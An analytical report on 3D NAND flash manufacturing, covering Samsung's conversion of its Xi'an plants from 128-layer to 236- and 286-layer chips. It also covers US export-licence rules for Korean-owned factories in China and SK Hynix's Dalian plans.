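The cell described so far is a charge-trap cell, which Samsung uses and SK Hynix uses in its own flash. Intel chose an older design, the floating gate, for the flash it made in Dalian, and SK Hynix inherited that design with the factory.

A floating gate stores electrons in a piece of conductive silicon surrounded by insulation. Electrons move freely within the silicon, so if one continuous film of it ran down the hole, the charge would spread from cell to cell. Each cell therefore needs a separate piece. To make these pieces, engineers etch small pockets sideways from the hole into the pile, fill the pockets with silicon, and remove the silicon that connects them. A charge-trap chip uses nitride instead, an insulator that holds electrons roughly where they enter, so one continuous film can serve all the cells along the hole.

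The floating-gate design also makes the deep etch harder. The storage pieces sit outside the original hole, so the hole can be only about as wide as the finished channel. In a charge-trap chip, the storage films go inside the hole, so the hole can start out wider. A narrower hole of the same depth is harder to etch, which limits how many layers fit in a deck.

Intel's chips fit this explanation. Its 144-layer floating-gate flash needed three decks of 48 layers each, while other companies' 176-layer charge-trap chips needed only two decks, according to Choe's *Upcoming New 3D NAND TLC Devices*. Dalian now makes 192-layer flash, and SK Hynix has been considering making chips there with layer counts in the mid-200s, as relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND* (2026). At 48 layers a deck, 192 layers take four decks and 240 take five. Each additional deck requires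 another deep etch and another alignment.

Floating gates are better at keeping charge in place because each cell has a separate storage piece. In charge-trap flash, cells share a nitride film, and charge can drift along it into a neighbouring cell. This drift gets worse as the layers get thinner, and imec is trying to solve it by cutting the nitride between cells, which is very difficult inside such narrow holes. Keeping the charge in place matters most when a cell stores four bits, because the chip then has to distinguish sixteen levels of charge. But charge-trap cells work at lower voltages, read and write faster, and survive more rewrites.

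For Samsung, converting Xi'an means moving to a later version of the same cell. If SK Hynix brings its own 238-layer design to Dalian, it will have to change the type of cell as well as the number of layers. That would be a much larger job, with more new equipment to install and more to learn.

### What a conversion costs

Part of the cost is lost production, because a line makes few or no chips while engineers remove machines, install new ones and run test wafers. Companies can limit the loss by converting a section at a time, or by installing equipment in unused space before stopping production, as Samsung is doing with its plating line. After the restart, finished chips still take weeks or months to appear because each wafer has to go through every manufacturing step.

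An earlier round of conversions was expected to cut Samsung's and SK Hynix's flash output in the first quarter of 2025 by more than 10% from its level in the second half of 2024, according to a Korean report relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung’s Xi’an Plant Set to Upgrade to 286-Layer NAND* (2025). But flash prices were falling at the time, which gave both companies reason to produce less. The 10% is a poor guide to how much output they would lose if they converted as quickly as possible.

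The new recipe also takes longer for each wafer. Depositing more films takes more hours, and a second deck requires another deep etch. The line therefore processes fewer wafers than before unless the company buys enough machines to make up for the extra time. Floor space can limit how many etchers it adds.

Yield, the share of chips that work, is usually low at first. A deep etch has more than 30 adjustable settings, including temperature, gas flow and power, and a poor combination can distort the holes across a whole wafer. The Taiwanese chipmaker Macronix used machine learning to tune 33 of them with data from just 25 wafers, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Methods like this should help factories raise yield sooner. 凤凰网 reports that Samsung's percentage yield for V9 has reached the low 90s, compared with just above 80 for the previous generation. Samsung has made V9 in Korea since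 2024, so Xi'an can start with a tested recipe, though its engineers still have to get the same results from their own machines.

### How fewer wafers can hold more data

Suppose a line processes 10,000 wafers a month and changes from 128 layers to 286. The new recipe takes longer, so assume that the line now manages only 8,000 wafers. Counting layers alone, its output becomes

(8,000 × 286) ÷ (10,000 × 128) = 1.79 times the old output.

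The line makes about 79% more storage from 20% fewer wafers. This calculation assumes that each layer holds as much data per unit of area as before, but Samsung has also changed the chip's layout. Bit density, measured in gigabits per square millimetre (Gb/mm²), reflects both the added layers and the new layout.

Chipmakers often present an early test chip at a conference and later sell a smaller version, so the density published for a conference chip may be lower than the finished product's. For Samsung's 128-layer generation, AnandTech listed a conference chip with 5 Gb/mm², while Tan measured 6.96 Gb/mm² in a finished product. The next generation's products were also denser than its conference chip, and Tan expected the same of V8.

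| Samsung generation | Layers | Decks | Control circuits | Conference chip, Gb/mm² | Product, Gb/mm² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V6 | 128 | 1 | Beside the cells | 5.0 | 6.96 |
| V7 | 176 | 2 | Beneath | 8.5 | 10.87 |
| V8 | 236 | 2 | Beneath | 11.55 | Over 14.5 (Tan's forecast) |
| V9 | 286 | 2 | Beneath | 17 (probably a test chip) | About 21.8 (estimate) |

The V9 figure of 17 comes from Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND*, which doesn't specify the kind of chip. eeNews Europe reported that Samsung advertised V9 as about 50% denser than V8. Adding 50% to V8's conference figure gives 17.3, so the 17 is very likely for a test chip too. Adding 50% to Tan's forecast for V8 products gives about 21.8, the best available estimate for V9 products.

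Based on the product versions of both chips, a V9 wafer holds about 3.1 times as much data as a V6 wafer, so the example line makes 0.8 × 3.1, or about 2.5 times its old output, a rise of 150%. Based on the conference chips, the rise is about 170%. Comparing the V9 test chip with the V6 product gives a rise of only 95%, but that comparison mixes two kinds of chip and is almost certainly too low.

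The added layers increase density by a factor of 2.2. If the control circuits took up 22% of the old chip, moving them beneath the cells increases it by another factor of about 1.3. Multiplied together, these give about 2.9, and tighter packing can explain the rest of the gain. Samsung has removed dummy holes, which took up space without storing data, according to StorageNewsletter's *Samsung Start Mass Production V9 TLC V-NAND*.

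Low yield reduces the gain but leaves most of it. If 95% of the old chips worked and 82% of the new ones do, output rises by about 115% instead of 150%. At a yield of 91%, it rises by about 140%.

The line in this example would also recover its lost production quickly. If the whole line stood idle for six months, it would lose the output of 60,000 old wafers. At the old yield, the converted line would produce the equivalent of 25,000 old wafers a month, 15,000 more than before, and would make up the loss in four months of full production. It would need to process only 3,200 wafers a month to match its original output.

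## What is Samsung changing in Xi'an?

Samsung makes flash memory in two plants in Xi'an, X1 and X2. X1 has moved from the 128-layer V6 to the 236-layer V8, and X2 is now moving to the 286-layer V9. If Samsung keeps to the schedule that Korean newspapers published in November 2026, V9 will make up about half of the site's capacity by the end of 2027. The site will probably process fewer wafers than it does now, although several outlets have called the upgrade an expansion.

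### Investment since 2014

Samsung began production in Xi'an in 2014 and agreed with the provincial government in 2017 to add a second plant, X2, according to Jeong's *Samsung Electronics Begins Equipment Installation for Phase 2 of Xi'an Plant 2*. It finished the first phase of X2, which cost $7 billion, in March 2020 and started installing machines for the $8 billion second phase a year later. In *Samsung Electronics Nears Full Operation of Xi'an Plant 2 in China*, Woo expected X2 to process 130,000 wafers a month at full capacity. Together with the 120,000 processed at the first plant, X1, that would bring the site to 250,000 a month, about half of Samsung's flash production at the time.

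Samsung invested 698.4 billion won in its Xi'an site in 2019 and largely held back from 2020 to 2023. It then invested 277.8 billion won in 2024 and 465.4 billion (about $310 million) in 2025. The 2025 figure was 67.5% higher than in 2024 but a third lower than in 2019. The Seoul Economic Daily drew these figures from Samsung's business reports, as relayed in TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026).

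These figures can't include everything Samsung spent. The second phase of X2 cost more than ten times the 2019 amount, and Samsung was installing machines for that phase in 2021, during the supposed pause. The newspaper's numbers probably cover a narrower category of investment. They are better evidence that spending picked up again after 2023 than of how much the factory cost.

By 2023 Samsung had a good reason to hold back spending. Flash was in such surplus that the company cut the number of wafers it started by nearly half, TrendForce reported. Even after the market recovered, Samsung spent less in Xi'an than SK Hynix spent on its Chinese plants. TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix Accelerate Expansion in China* (2026) reports that the two companies together invested 1.5 trillion won in China in 2025, with less than a third coming from Samsung.

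### V8 first, then V9

Samsung had been working on the change from V6 to V8 since 2023, according to a BusinessKorea report that TrendForce relayed in February 2025. Samsung started V8 production a few days before completing the investment on 30 March 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins V9 NAND Cleanroom Build-Out in Xi’an Following V8 Ramp-Up* (2026). TrendForce also relayed that X2's move to V9 was the next phase.

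The work reduced Samsung's output slightly. Xi'an had been processing around 150,000 wafers a month, and by April 2026 its output had fallen by 5–6%, according to an estimate in TrendForce's *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026). The small drop suggests that Samsung converted the lines in sections and kept most of the site running.

Reports disagree about whether Samsung has stopped making V6 in Xi'an. In early April, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Selling 100+ Tools from Xi’an and Korea* (2026) relayed a Korean report that it had. In May, industry observers said only that production was winding down, and in November Korean newspapers described V6 lines that Samsung had yet to convert. The simplest explanation is that V6 ended in X1 and continued in X2. 凤凰网's account of the November reports fits this explanation, as it places the V8 lines in the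 first plant and the remaining V6 lines in the second.

The April report also linked the upgrade to a sale of idle equipment, including 86 machines from Xi'an. The link is weak, because most of the machines on sale in Xi'an and Korea were for older processes of 65 to 90 nm, and another Korean outlet described them as mainly foundry tools, which companies use to make chips designed by others. Samsung may just have been getting rid of equipment it no longer needed.

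V9 is running more than a year late. In February 2025, Samsung planned to bring in the equipment within months and set up a line for 2,000 to 5,000 wafers a month in the second half of that year. In March and April 2026, Korean newspapers expected the whole transition to finish by the end of 2026. By May, Samsung had only begun preparing the clean rooms, and full-scale output had slipped to 2027, with V8 and V9 running side by side in the meantime. Reuters reported a goal of 5,000 wafers a month for December 2026, which is the upper end of the range Samsung had planned for 2025.

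The fall in flash prices in early 2025 may explain part of the delay, because it left Samsung little to gain by hurrying. Uncertainty about American equipment licences could also have slowed Samsung down, although ETNews suggested that tighter restrictions made it speed up.

### Monami and the November reports

Under the Monami project, Samsung aims to raise V9 output from 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 to 40,000 a month by December 2027. Both targets come from a single Reuters source, and 권 relayed the second.

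On 24 November, BusinessKorea reported a larger plan, citing industry sources, and the Seoul Economic Daily added details. 凤凰网 relayed both reports the next day. Samsung intends to raise X2's V9 capacity from about 10,000 to 50,000 wafers a month within a year. It plans to convert 20–30% of the existing V6 lines and build a new plating line in an empty clean room in X2. 界面's *三星电子据悉拟扩大西安工厂先进NAND闪存产能，供应AI数据中心* (2026) gives the same wafer numbers and schedule, with equipment arriving around February 2027 and the conversion finishing by November.

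| | Reuters, October 2026 | Korean newspapers, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 | About 10,000 wafers a month in November 2026 |
| Target | 40,000 in December 2027 | About 50,000 by November 2027 |
| Increase | Eightfold | Fivefold |
| Where the V9 lines go | Existing lines; Samsung says it is adding no capacity | Partly converted V6 lines, partly unused space |

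Both sets of numbers could be right if Reuters was reporting output and the Korean newspapers were reporting capacity. Korean and Chinese have separate words for the two. 권's account of the Reuters story uses the word for output, while 凤凰网 and 界面 use the word for capacity in their accounts of the November reports. In that case, X2 would use half of its V9 capacity at the end of 2026 and 80% of it a year later, which is plausible because a new line normally runs below capacity while engineers adjust the machines.

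Samsung might instead have raised its target between October and November, or one of the sources might be wrong. But a sudden change of plan is less likely because, according to 赵, ZDNet Korea had already reported in August a planned capacity of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for the V9 line. Both targets had therefore been reported two months before the Reuters story.

The schedule is tight. If the equipment arrives in February, Samsung will have about nine months to install it and get it working. Industry experts told the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that such transitions take at least six months and can take more than a year. Samsung is trying to save time by sending production engineers to Xi'an from its Korean factories at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, starting in November 2026. It also obtained special permits to send about 500 people there in 2020, during the pandemic.

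The etchers may be the main constraint. According to ZDNet Korea, Samsung will order the extra ones by the end of 2026 but won't carry out that investment until the second half of 2027, so some could arrive just before the November deadline or after it. Samsung could still have most of the line in place by then, but X2's output at the end of 2027 seems likely to be closer to 40,000 wafers a month than 50,000.

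### Is Samsung adding capacity?

In October, Samsung told Reuters that it was neither expanding capacity nor building new fabs. A month later, Korean newspapers described new equipment going into an empty clean room at an existing plant. That isn't a new fab, but whether it expands capacity depends on how one counts capacity.

Converting V6 lines can't supply all of the new V9 capacity. When Woo described X2 in 2021, its planned capacity was 130,000 wafers a month. If all of those wafers were still V6, converting 30% of the lines would yield at most 39,000 V9 wafers a month, slightly less than the 40,000 that Samsung wants to add. X2 must be making fewer V6 wafers than that, because the whole site, including X1, was processing only about 142,000 wafers a month in April. V9's longer process also reduces the number of wafers that converted lines can produce. At least some of the increase must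 therefore come from machines in space that Samsung isn't using for V6 now.

界面's wording supports this. It mentions additional capacity at X2, all of it for V9, and the converted V6 lines as two separate things.

The site's total capacity, though, appears to be shrinking. BusinessKorea expects Samsung's flash capacity in China to be about 100,000 wafers a month when the work is finished, including the V8 lines in X1. That is a third less than the 150,000 that Xi'an processed before the conversions and less than half of the 250,000 planned in 2021. Samsung can therefore open new V9 lines and truthfully say it isn't expanding the site's capacity in wafers. Whether that satisfies the US government depends on how its licences define capacity.

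The 100,000 figure leaves little room for V6. If X2 processes 50,000 wafers of V9, only 50,000 remain for the V8 lines in X1 and the 70–80% of V6 lines that Samsung isn't converting. Either Samsung plans to close most of those V6 lines, or BusinessKorea counted only the newer generations. Closing them would make sense because demand for consumer flash is weak. If they stay open, the site will process more than 100,000 wafers and its capacity may not shrink much.

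At the product densities estimated for each generation, 100,000 wafers split evenly between V8 and V9 would hold over 70% more data than 150,000 V6 wafers.

### What Samsung gets from V9

Samsung began mass-producing V9 in April 2024, starting with a chip that stores one terabit (128 GB) at three bits per cell. A 30-terabyte drive needs about 240 of them. Samsung said the chip used 10% less power than the previous generation and could transfer data 33% faster, at up to 3.2 gigabits a second.

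That speed is for a single data pin. A flash chip has eight, so a drive can move up to 3.2 GB a second over each channel between its controller and the flash. The drive needs at least ten channels to fill the 32 GB a second of a PCIe 6.0 connection, and would need fourteen at the previous generation's speed of 2.4 gigabits a second per pin. The faster speed is an advantage for data centre drives, but makes little difference in a phone or a cheap laptop.

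Samsung's main V9 drive for AI servers, the PM1763, uses this newer connection, and 凤凰网 reports that it works with Nvidia's latest AI platform. Samsung advertises the drive as more than 1.8 times as energy-efficient as its predecessor. The flash chips use only 10% less power, so much of the gain probably comes from the controller and the faster connection.

Samsung also makes a QLC version of V9. Hwang reports in *Samsung mass-produces QLC V9 NAND to lead AI storage market* that, according to Samsung, it fits 86% more data into the same area than the company's previous QLC flash, writes twice as fast, and uses about half as much power when writing. The three-bit version gained only about 50% in density from V8 to V9, which suggests that Samsung was comparing the QLC version with a QLC chip older than V8. Samsung plans more high-capacity QLC drives for AI customers, but the November reports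 don't specify how X2 will divide its V9 wafers between the three-bit and QLC versions.

凤凰网 doesn't name the factory that achieved the reported V9 yield in the low 90s. It is more likely to be in Korea, where Samsung has made V9 for over two years, than in Xi'an, where production is just starting. Xi'an's first V9 wafers will probably have a lower yield. The figure of just above 80% for the previous generation, V8, is also odd, because V8 has been in production longer. That figure may come from earlier in V8's production, in which case the two yields aren't comparable.

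### How far Xi'an is behind Korea

Samsung's Xi'an factory reached about 10,000 V9 wafers a month more than two and a half years after the company started mass-producing V9. It won't make V9 in large volumes until 2027, about three years after mass production started. For now, Xi'an mostly makes V8 or older chips, while Samsung's Pyeongtaek factory in Korea mass-produces V9.

Samsung plans to make V10, its generation with more than 400 layers, in Korea first, but V10 is also late. In early 2025, BusinessKorea said initial production might start at Pyeongtaek in the second half of that year. Chiang and Chen had reported a 2026 launch in *Samsung plans 400+ layer NAND and cutting-edge DRAM for 2026*, and Samsung later planned to install the line in the first half of 2026 and start mass production in the second. In May 2026, ETNews found that Samsung had still not ordered much of the equipment.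 At the end of November, 凤凰网 still gave 286 layers as Samsung's standard outside China.

If V10 is delayed further, Xi'an could spend part of 2027 making the same generation of chip as Samsung's most advanced Korean lines, partly because progress in Korea has slowed. That would be a big change from early 2026, when Xi'an was still phasing out a chip three generations older than V9.

In Korea, Samsung is switching from flash to DRAM at Hwaseong, and Wang and Chen, in *Samsung reportedly converts NAND lines to DRAM*, described preparations to convert parts of the flash lines at Pyeongtaek as well. Some technology companies had offered up to 70% more for high-capacity server DRAM and still couldn't get enough.

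This doesn't necessarily make Samsung more dependent on Xi'an, because flash capacity is falling in both countries. Samsung processed around 450,000 flash wafers a month worldwide before the cuts of early 2025, and Xi'an's 150,000 would have been a third of that. BusinessKorea expects Xi'an's planned 100,000 to also be about a third, which implies a worldwide total of roughly 300,000. The estimates come from different sources, so the shares may match partly by coincidence. If they are right, X2's V9 lines alone will have about a sixth of Samsung's flash capacity.

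## What do US export rules allow at these factories?

Samsung and SK Hynix need US permission to bring almost any American machine or spare part into their factories in Xi'an, Dalian and Wuxi. Under its published policy, the US grants licences for what the factories need to keep running, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology, which would seem to rule out V9. Both companies are upgrading anyway. US law keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders can only infer their terms. Most likely the licences allow more than the published policy suggests, but Samsung still needs new approval for much of the American equipment in its V9 plan.

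### The 2022 thresholds

On 7 October 2022, BIS began requiring licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. A flash factory counts as advanced if its chips have 128 layers or more. A DRAM factory originally counted if its chips had a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Half-pitch is half the distance from one line of the circuit to the next, so a smaller number means a denser chip. Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* incorrectly gives the DRAM limit as below 18 nm. In December 2024, BIS replaced half-pitch with measures of cell area and density.

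Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on the chips a factory makes, not on how advanced the machine is. Once a factory is over the threshold, suppliers need a licence for any item subject to US export regulations that the factory will use to develop or produce those chips, including machines that would suit much older products.

All three Korean-owned factories already met the thresholds when the rules took effect. Samsung's V6 flash has exactly 128 layers, Dalian was making 144-layer flash, and Wuxi's DRAM was finer than 18 nm. Refitting Xi'an for 286 layers therefore doesn't cross a new threshold, since Samsung already needed permission for V6 equipment. BIS introduced the distinction between running a factory and upgrading it later, in a policy on which licences to grant.

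Without an exemption, the 2022 rule could have prevented the factories from replacing worn parts. The US government therefore initially waived the restrictions for foreign-owned factories, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix lasted one year.

### Validated end-user status

In October 2023, BIS gave the companies a longer-lasting exemption by expanding their validated end-user status, which had no expiry date. Normally a supplier applies for a licence to ship to a particular customer. With this status, the government vets the customer instead, and any supplier can ship eligible goods to the customer's named factories. BIS created the system in 2007, and a committee with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce decides who qualifies.

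According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies*, the 2023 version of the authorization covered everything under US export regulations that Samsung needed to make flash and SK Hynix needed to make DRAM, except EUV machines and their specialised parts, software and technology. The firm's summary mentions no limit on the number of flash layers. Since making flash doesn't require EUV, Samsung could apparently have imported everything it needed for V9.

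Dalian had its own entry on the BIS list, still in Intel's name. The eligible goods varied by factory, so Dalian's permission may have been narrower than Xi'an's.

### The revocation and the 2025 policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 29 August 2025 that it would end the exemption. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the exemption a "Biden-era loophole" and argued that it put American companies at a disadvantage because no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The companies had 120 days from the rule's publication on 2 September, until 31 December, to obtain licences.

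BIS also said in the press release that it would grant the companies' applications for licences to "operate their existing fabs in China", but that it "does not intend to grant licenses to expand capacity or upgrade technology".

That sentence isn't in the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), which removes three company names from a list and doesn't mention capacity or upgrades. The policy is a statement of intent, so BIS can make an exception without changing any rule or telling the public.

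BIS expected the change to produce about 1,000 extra licence applications a year and estimated that submitting them would take 495 hours, or about half an hour each. Delays were a bigger worry, because thousands of applications to export goods and technology to China were already stuck, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the same outlet that the revocation would make it harder for the Korean companies to keep moving to more advanced chips in China.

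The US government approved equipment shipments a year at a time. The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported this on 30 December, one day before the old status ended. According to Jin, in *Samsung, SK Hynix Granted Licenses to Export Chipmaking Gear to China*, the news came from two unnamed people, and Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment.

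The annual licences limit quantities, which the old validated end-user status apparently did not. A company now has to predict how many machines and parts it will need, and a machine that arrives after the end of the year needs a new approval. Samsung's validated end-user status ended on 31 December 2025, so a claim TrendForce relayed in March 2026 is wrong that Samsung "retains" it, but right that Samsung must get yearly approval.

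### Parts, servicing and foreign equipment

The US rules cover physical goods, software and technical information, so a factory needs permission for American spare parts and software updates as well as new machines. This is probably why BIS expected so many applications from only three factories.

The rules on servicing are less clear. An engineer who brings a replacement part or controlled technical data is exporting something that may need a licence. The 2022 rules also restrict how American citizens and companies can support advanced chip production in China, even when the equipment isn't American. Samsung and SK Hynix can currently have their machines maintained, but both fear that future restrictions could cover the servicing, repair or replacement of Western equipment already in their factories, according to an August 2026 Reuters report carried by WDEZ. A ban on servicing could do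 more damage than a ban on new machines, because existing machines will eventually stop working if nobody is allowed to repair them.

American rules can also apply to equipment that has never been in the United States:

- An American machine remains under US control after its first sale. If SK Hynix moves one from Korea to China, US law treats the move as a re-export, which can need a licence.
- A foreign machine can fall under the rules if controlled American parts account for enough of its value, usually more than 25% for goods going to China.
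- A machine can also fall under the rules because its maker used American technology, even if it contains few American parts. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule.

On 2 December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment (Holland & Knight, 2024). The extended rule can apply to a machine that contains even one chip made with American technology, as most modern equipment does. BIS exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls, but not equipment from South Korea, Singapore or Malaysia. An American company therefore can't avoid the rules by building its etchers in Southeast Asia.

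This made little difference to Samsung's Xi'an factory while Samsung had validated end-user status, because the status also covered foreign-made equipment subject to US export controls. Since the US revoked that status, Samsung has needed a licence for this equipment too.

### How the upgrades compare with the policy

Most of the upgrades described by Reuters and the Korean press conflict with the 2025 policy if "upgrade technology" has its ordinary meaning.

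| Upgrade | Better technology? | More wafers? | Evidence of US permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xi'an, V6 to V8 | Yes, from 128 to 236 layers | No | Samsung finished in March 2026, so much of the equipment may have arrived under the old status |
| Xi'an, V9 | Yes, 286 layers | Probably not for the whole site | Samsung's statement that it complies |
| Dalian, existing lines | Yes, from 192 to 240 layers or more | Not reported | One unnamed person: permission for up to 240 layers |
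| Dalian, unused space | Not clear | Probably | The Commerce Department has not approved the new application |
| Wuxi, 1z to 1a DRAM | Yes | Not reported | Much of the investment came in 2025, under the old status |

Samsung says it is complying with US export rules and adding no capacity. But BIS said it didn't intend to license either added capacity or better technology, and Samsung itself calls the work an upgrade. The work may not count as an expansion if capacity is measured in wafers rather than bits, but moving from 128 layers to 286 is more than ordinary maintenance.

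How the limit on capacity applies is also open to dispute. Samsung plans to put a plating line in an empty clean room at X2. SK Hynix also wants to install equipment in an empty clean room, in Dalian, and argues that this should be allowed because it isn't constructing a new facility. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) reports that Washington appears to see that plan as an expansion or upgrade. Samsung has a better case if Xi'an's total falls to 100,000 wafers a month, as BusinessKorea expects. But SK Hynix's case shows that using an existing building isn't enough to satisfy BIS.

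BIS didn't explain how the upgrades fit the policy when it answered Reuters in October, and the share of the equipment it has licensed still isn't public. Four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true.

### Equipment imported before the deadline

Samsung and SK Hynix could import American equipment under their old status until the end of 2025, and both invested heavily that year. Samsung's reported investment in Xi'an rose by two-thirds. SK Hynix's rose by 52% in Dalian, to 440.6 billion won (about $290 million), and doubled in Wuxi, to 581 billion won, according to TrendForce. The Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo reported that SK Hynix's equipment investment in its Chinese plants grew tenfold. It also reported that about 90% of the year's equipment transactions were at Wuxi and that SK Hynix had sent some machines there from Korea.

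The companies may have been stocking up before the deadline, but rising demand for memory also gave them reason to spend. BIS announced the deadline only four months before the end of the year, and the annual figures don't show whether the spending came before or after the announcement.

Samsung could have carried out most of the V8 upgrade with machines it imported before losing the status that let it receive them without a licence. It completed the investment three months after losing that status, so many of the machines were probably already in Xi'an. The revocation didn't require Samsung to remove any equipment.

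Samsung may also be able to use its existing etchers for some of the V9 work if it processes fewer wafers, because each of V9's two decks is about as tall as V6's single deck. Xi'an's 150,000 V6 wafers a month needed one deep etch each. If the site goes down to 100,000 wafers a month, all with two decks, it will need 200,000 deep etches, about a third more. This estimate is rough because V8's decks are shallower and V9 may require more precise etching than the old machines can manage, but Samsung may still be able to do much of the etching with equipment it already owns.

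It couldn't complete its plan, because the plan also includes new machines due in 2027. Any American machines among them will need a licence valid that year.

### What the licences may allow

The best evidence that the licences allow upgrades is SK Hynix's reported permission to make chips with up to 240 layers in Dalian. According to 金融界, the person who told Reuters about the permission also said the company might ask to do research there on chips with more than 300 layers. These claims suggest that Washington has capped the number of layers at Dalian, and that the cap is above the factory's current technology.

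The evidence is thin: it comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include a date. The US government might have set the limit before revoking the old status, in which case the limit would be weak evidence of the 2025 policy. But SK Hynix could hardly rely on the limit today unless BIS still accepted it.

A limit of 240 layers would be just high enough for SK Hynix's 238-layer design and Samsung's V8, but not for Samsung's V9. No source has reported a layer limit for Samsung, so it may have a different one or none. If Samsung has the same limit as SK Hynix, it would need special permission for V9, and its claim to be complying with the rules would depend on that permission.

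Limits on the number of machines may matter as much as any limit on layers. BIS might license enough etchers to replace those that wear out, which would fit its promise to keep the factories running. V9 requires more etching per wafer, so Samsung would have to use those etchers carefully or process fewer wafers. Toolmakers stop selling old models, so replacing worn-out machines can improve a factory over time. The published policy doesn't specify how BIS treats a replacement that is better than the original machine.

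In mid-October, SK Hynix told Reuters that it was installing equipment in Mod B, Dalian's newer building, with US approval and was not seeking to expand capacity, according to 권. The building still has empty space, and the company has reportedly requested more equipment to fill it. The statement therefore probably refers to machines that BIS had already licensed, and gives little indication of whether BIS will license the rest.

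### Avoiding American equipment

Samsung could reduce its need for licences by buying equipment that the US rules don't cover. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes etching machines for flash memory, and BIS exempted Japanese equipment from its 2024 extension of the rules. But Japan introduced its own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, so a Japanese machine may need a licence from the Japanese government instead.

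The factories might also use Chinese equipment. The August Reuters report was about tests of etchers from AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker. According to the version in Gulf Times, Samsung denied having tested, or considered testing, AMEC's equipment for use in its Chinese factory, and SK Hynix declined to comment. Even after a successful test, replacing the American machines in a production line would take much more work.

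There is no good evidence that either company is converting its lines without American equipment. The Dalian factory uses machines from Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, three of the largest American toolmakers. KLA specialises in measuring and inspecting wafers, which becomes harder as manufacturers add layers. A line cannot run if any type of machine it needs is missing, so Samsung would need fewer American licences if it bought Japanese etchers, but it would still need some.

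### A looser policy

BIS may also be applying its policy less strictly than written. Both companies have publicly confirmed technology upgrades, and BIS did not object when Reuters asked. The stalled application in Dalian is for equipment to fill unused space. This pattern would make sense if BIS cared more about additional production lines than about newer chips on existing ones.

But in late October 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told SK Hynix that the US didn't want more American tools going to China to upgrade or expand factories, according to a Reuters source. Nam also reports that the present licences exclude equipment for improving technology or adding capacity. If Kessler literally applies what he told SK Hynix in 2027, Samsung will have trouble getting the American machines it needs for V9.

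The most convincing explanation for the upgrades is still that the licences have unpublished terms, though equipment already in the factories also helped. When BIS approved the 2026 licences, it may have allowed each company some technical progress and refused anything beyond that. This would be looser than the published policy, but it would fit Samsung's claim of compliance, the 240-layer permission and Kessler's resistance to further shipments. Even if this explanation is right, Samsung may not have permission for all of its planned V9 production.

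### The 2027 licences and the MATCH Act

Samsung's schedule now depends heavily on the next annual licence. The 2026 approval covers the first 5,000 to 10,000 V9 wafers a month, if it covers V9 at all, but most of the planned increase comes in 2027.

SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for Dalian in early November, according to AsiaOne. This licence covers equipment to keep the factory running and is separate from the application to fill its empty space. Neither AsiaOne nor Nam reports the status of Samsung's 2027 licence. News of the 2026 licences came only two days before the new year, so the lack of a public decision isn't alarming by itself. But both companies have been planning investment for 2027 without public evidence that they can import the equipment.

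If the licences were late, the factories could keep running for a while on their existing machines and stocks of parts. A delay would hurt the conversion sooner, because Samsung's schedule is already tight. Wang noted in August that future access to Western equipment was becoming less predictable.

The MATCH Act, a US bill still pending on 2 December, could make that access more difficult. According to *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026), it would apply the same restrictions to allied countries such as South Korea and Japan. The article also reports that the bill could harm production and conversions at the Korean companies' Chinese factories, though some analysts think the companies would benefit overall because it would also hold back YMTC and CXMT.

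The effect on Xi'an would depend on whether the final law exempted Korean-owned factories and whether it covered servicing and parts. If it extended the restrictions to Japanese equipment without such an exemption, Samsung could no longer buy from Japanese toolmakers when BIS refused to license an American machine. This would be a particular problem for Samsung if it had ordered etchers but not yet received them.

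## What does SK Hynix want to do in Dalian, and how did New York become involved?

SK Hynix wants to convert the existing lines at its flash factory in Dalian from 192 layers to about 240, and it reportedly has US permission to do so. It also wants to put more machines into a partly empty building called Mod B, but it doesn't have permission for that. New York became involved because Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, was willing to build two factories there if Washington approved the machines for Mod B. The approval never came, and on 4 December 2026 Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. The missing licences were probably the main reason, though there is little direct evidence for this.

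### How SK Hynix came to own Intel's factory

SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's flash business for $9 billion, in two stages. At the end of 2021 it paid $7 billion for the Dalian factory and the solid-state drive business, which became Solidigm. Until SK Hynix paid the remaining $2 billion or so in March 2025, Intel kept the rights to the chip designs and the manufacturing process and continued making the flash in Dalian. This long handover may be one reason Dalian still makes Intel's floating-gate flash instead of SK Hynix's own kind.

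China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approved the purchase in December 2021 on several conditions. SK Hynix had to sell enterprise SSDs in China at reasonable prices, help another company enter that market, and keep increasing its own production of enterprise SSDs for five years. Ten months later, the US began restricting the equipment that Dalian needs to make more flash for these drives. The production condition doesn't strictly require SK Hynix to expand Dalian, because it applies to finished drives, which the company can also build with flash from Korea. But the US restrictions made it harder for SK Hynix to grow the business as it had promised China.

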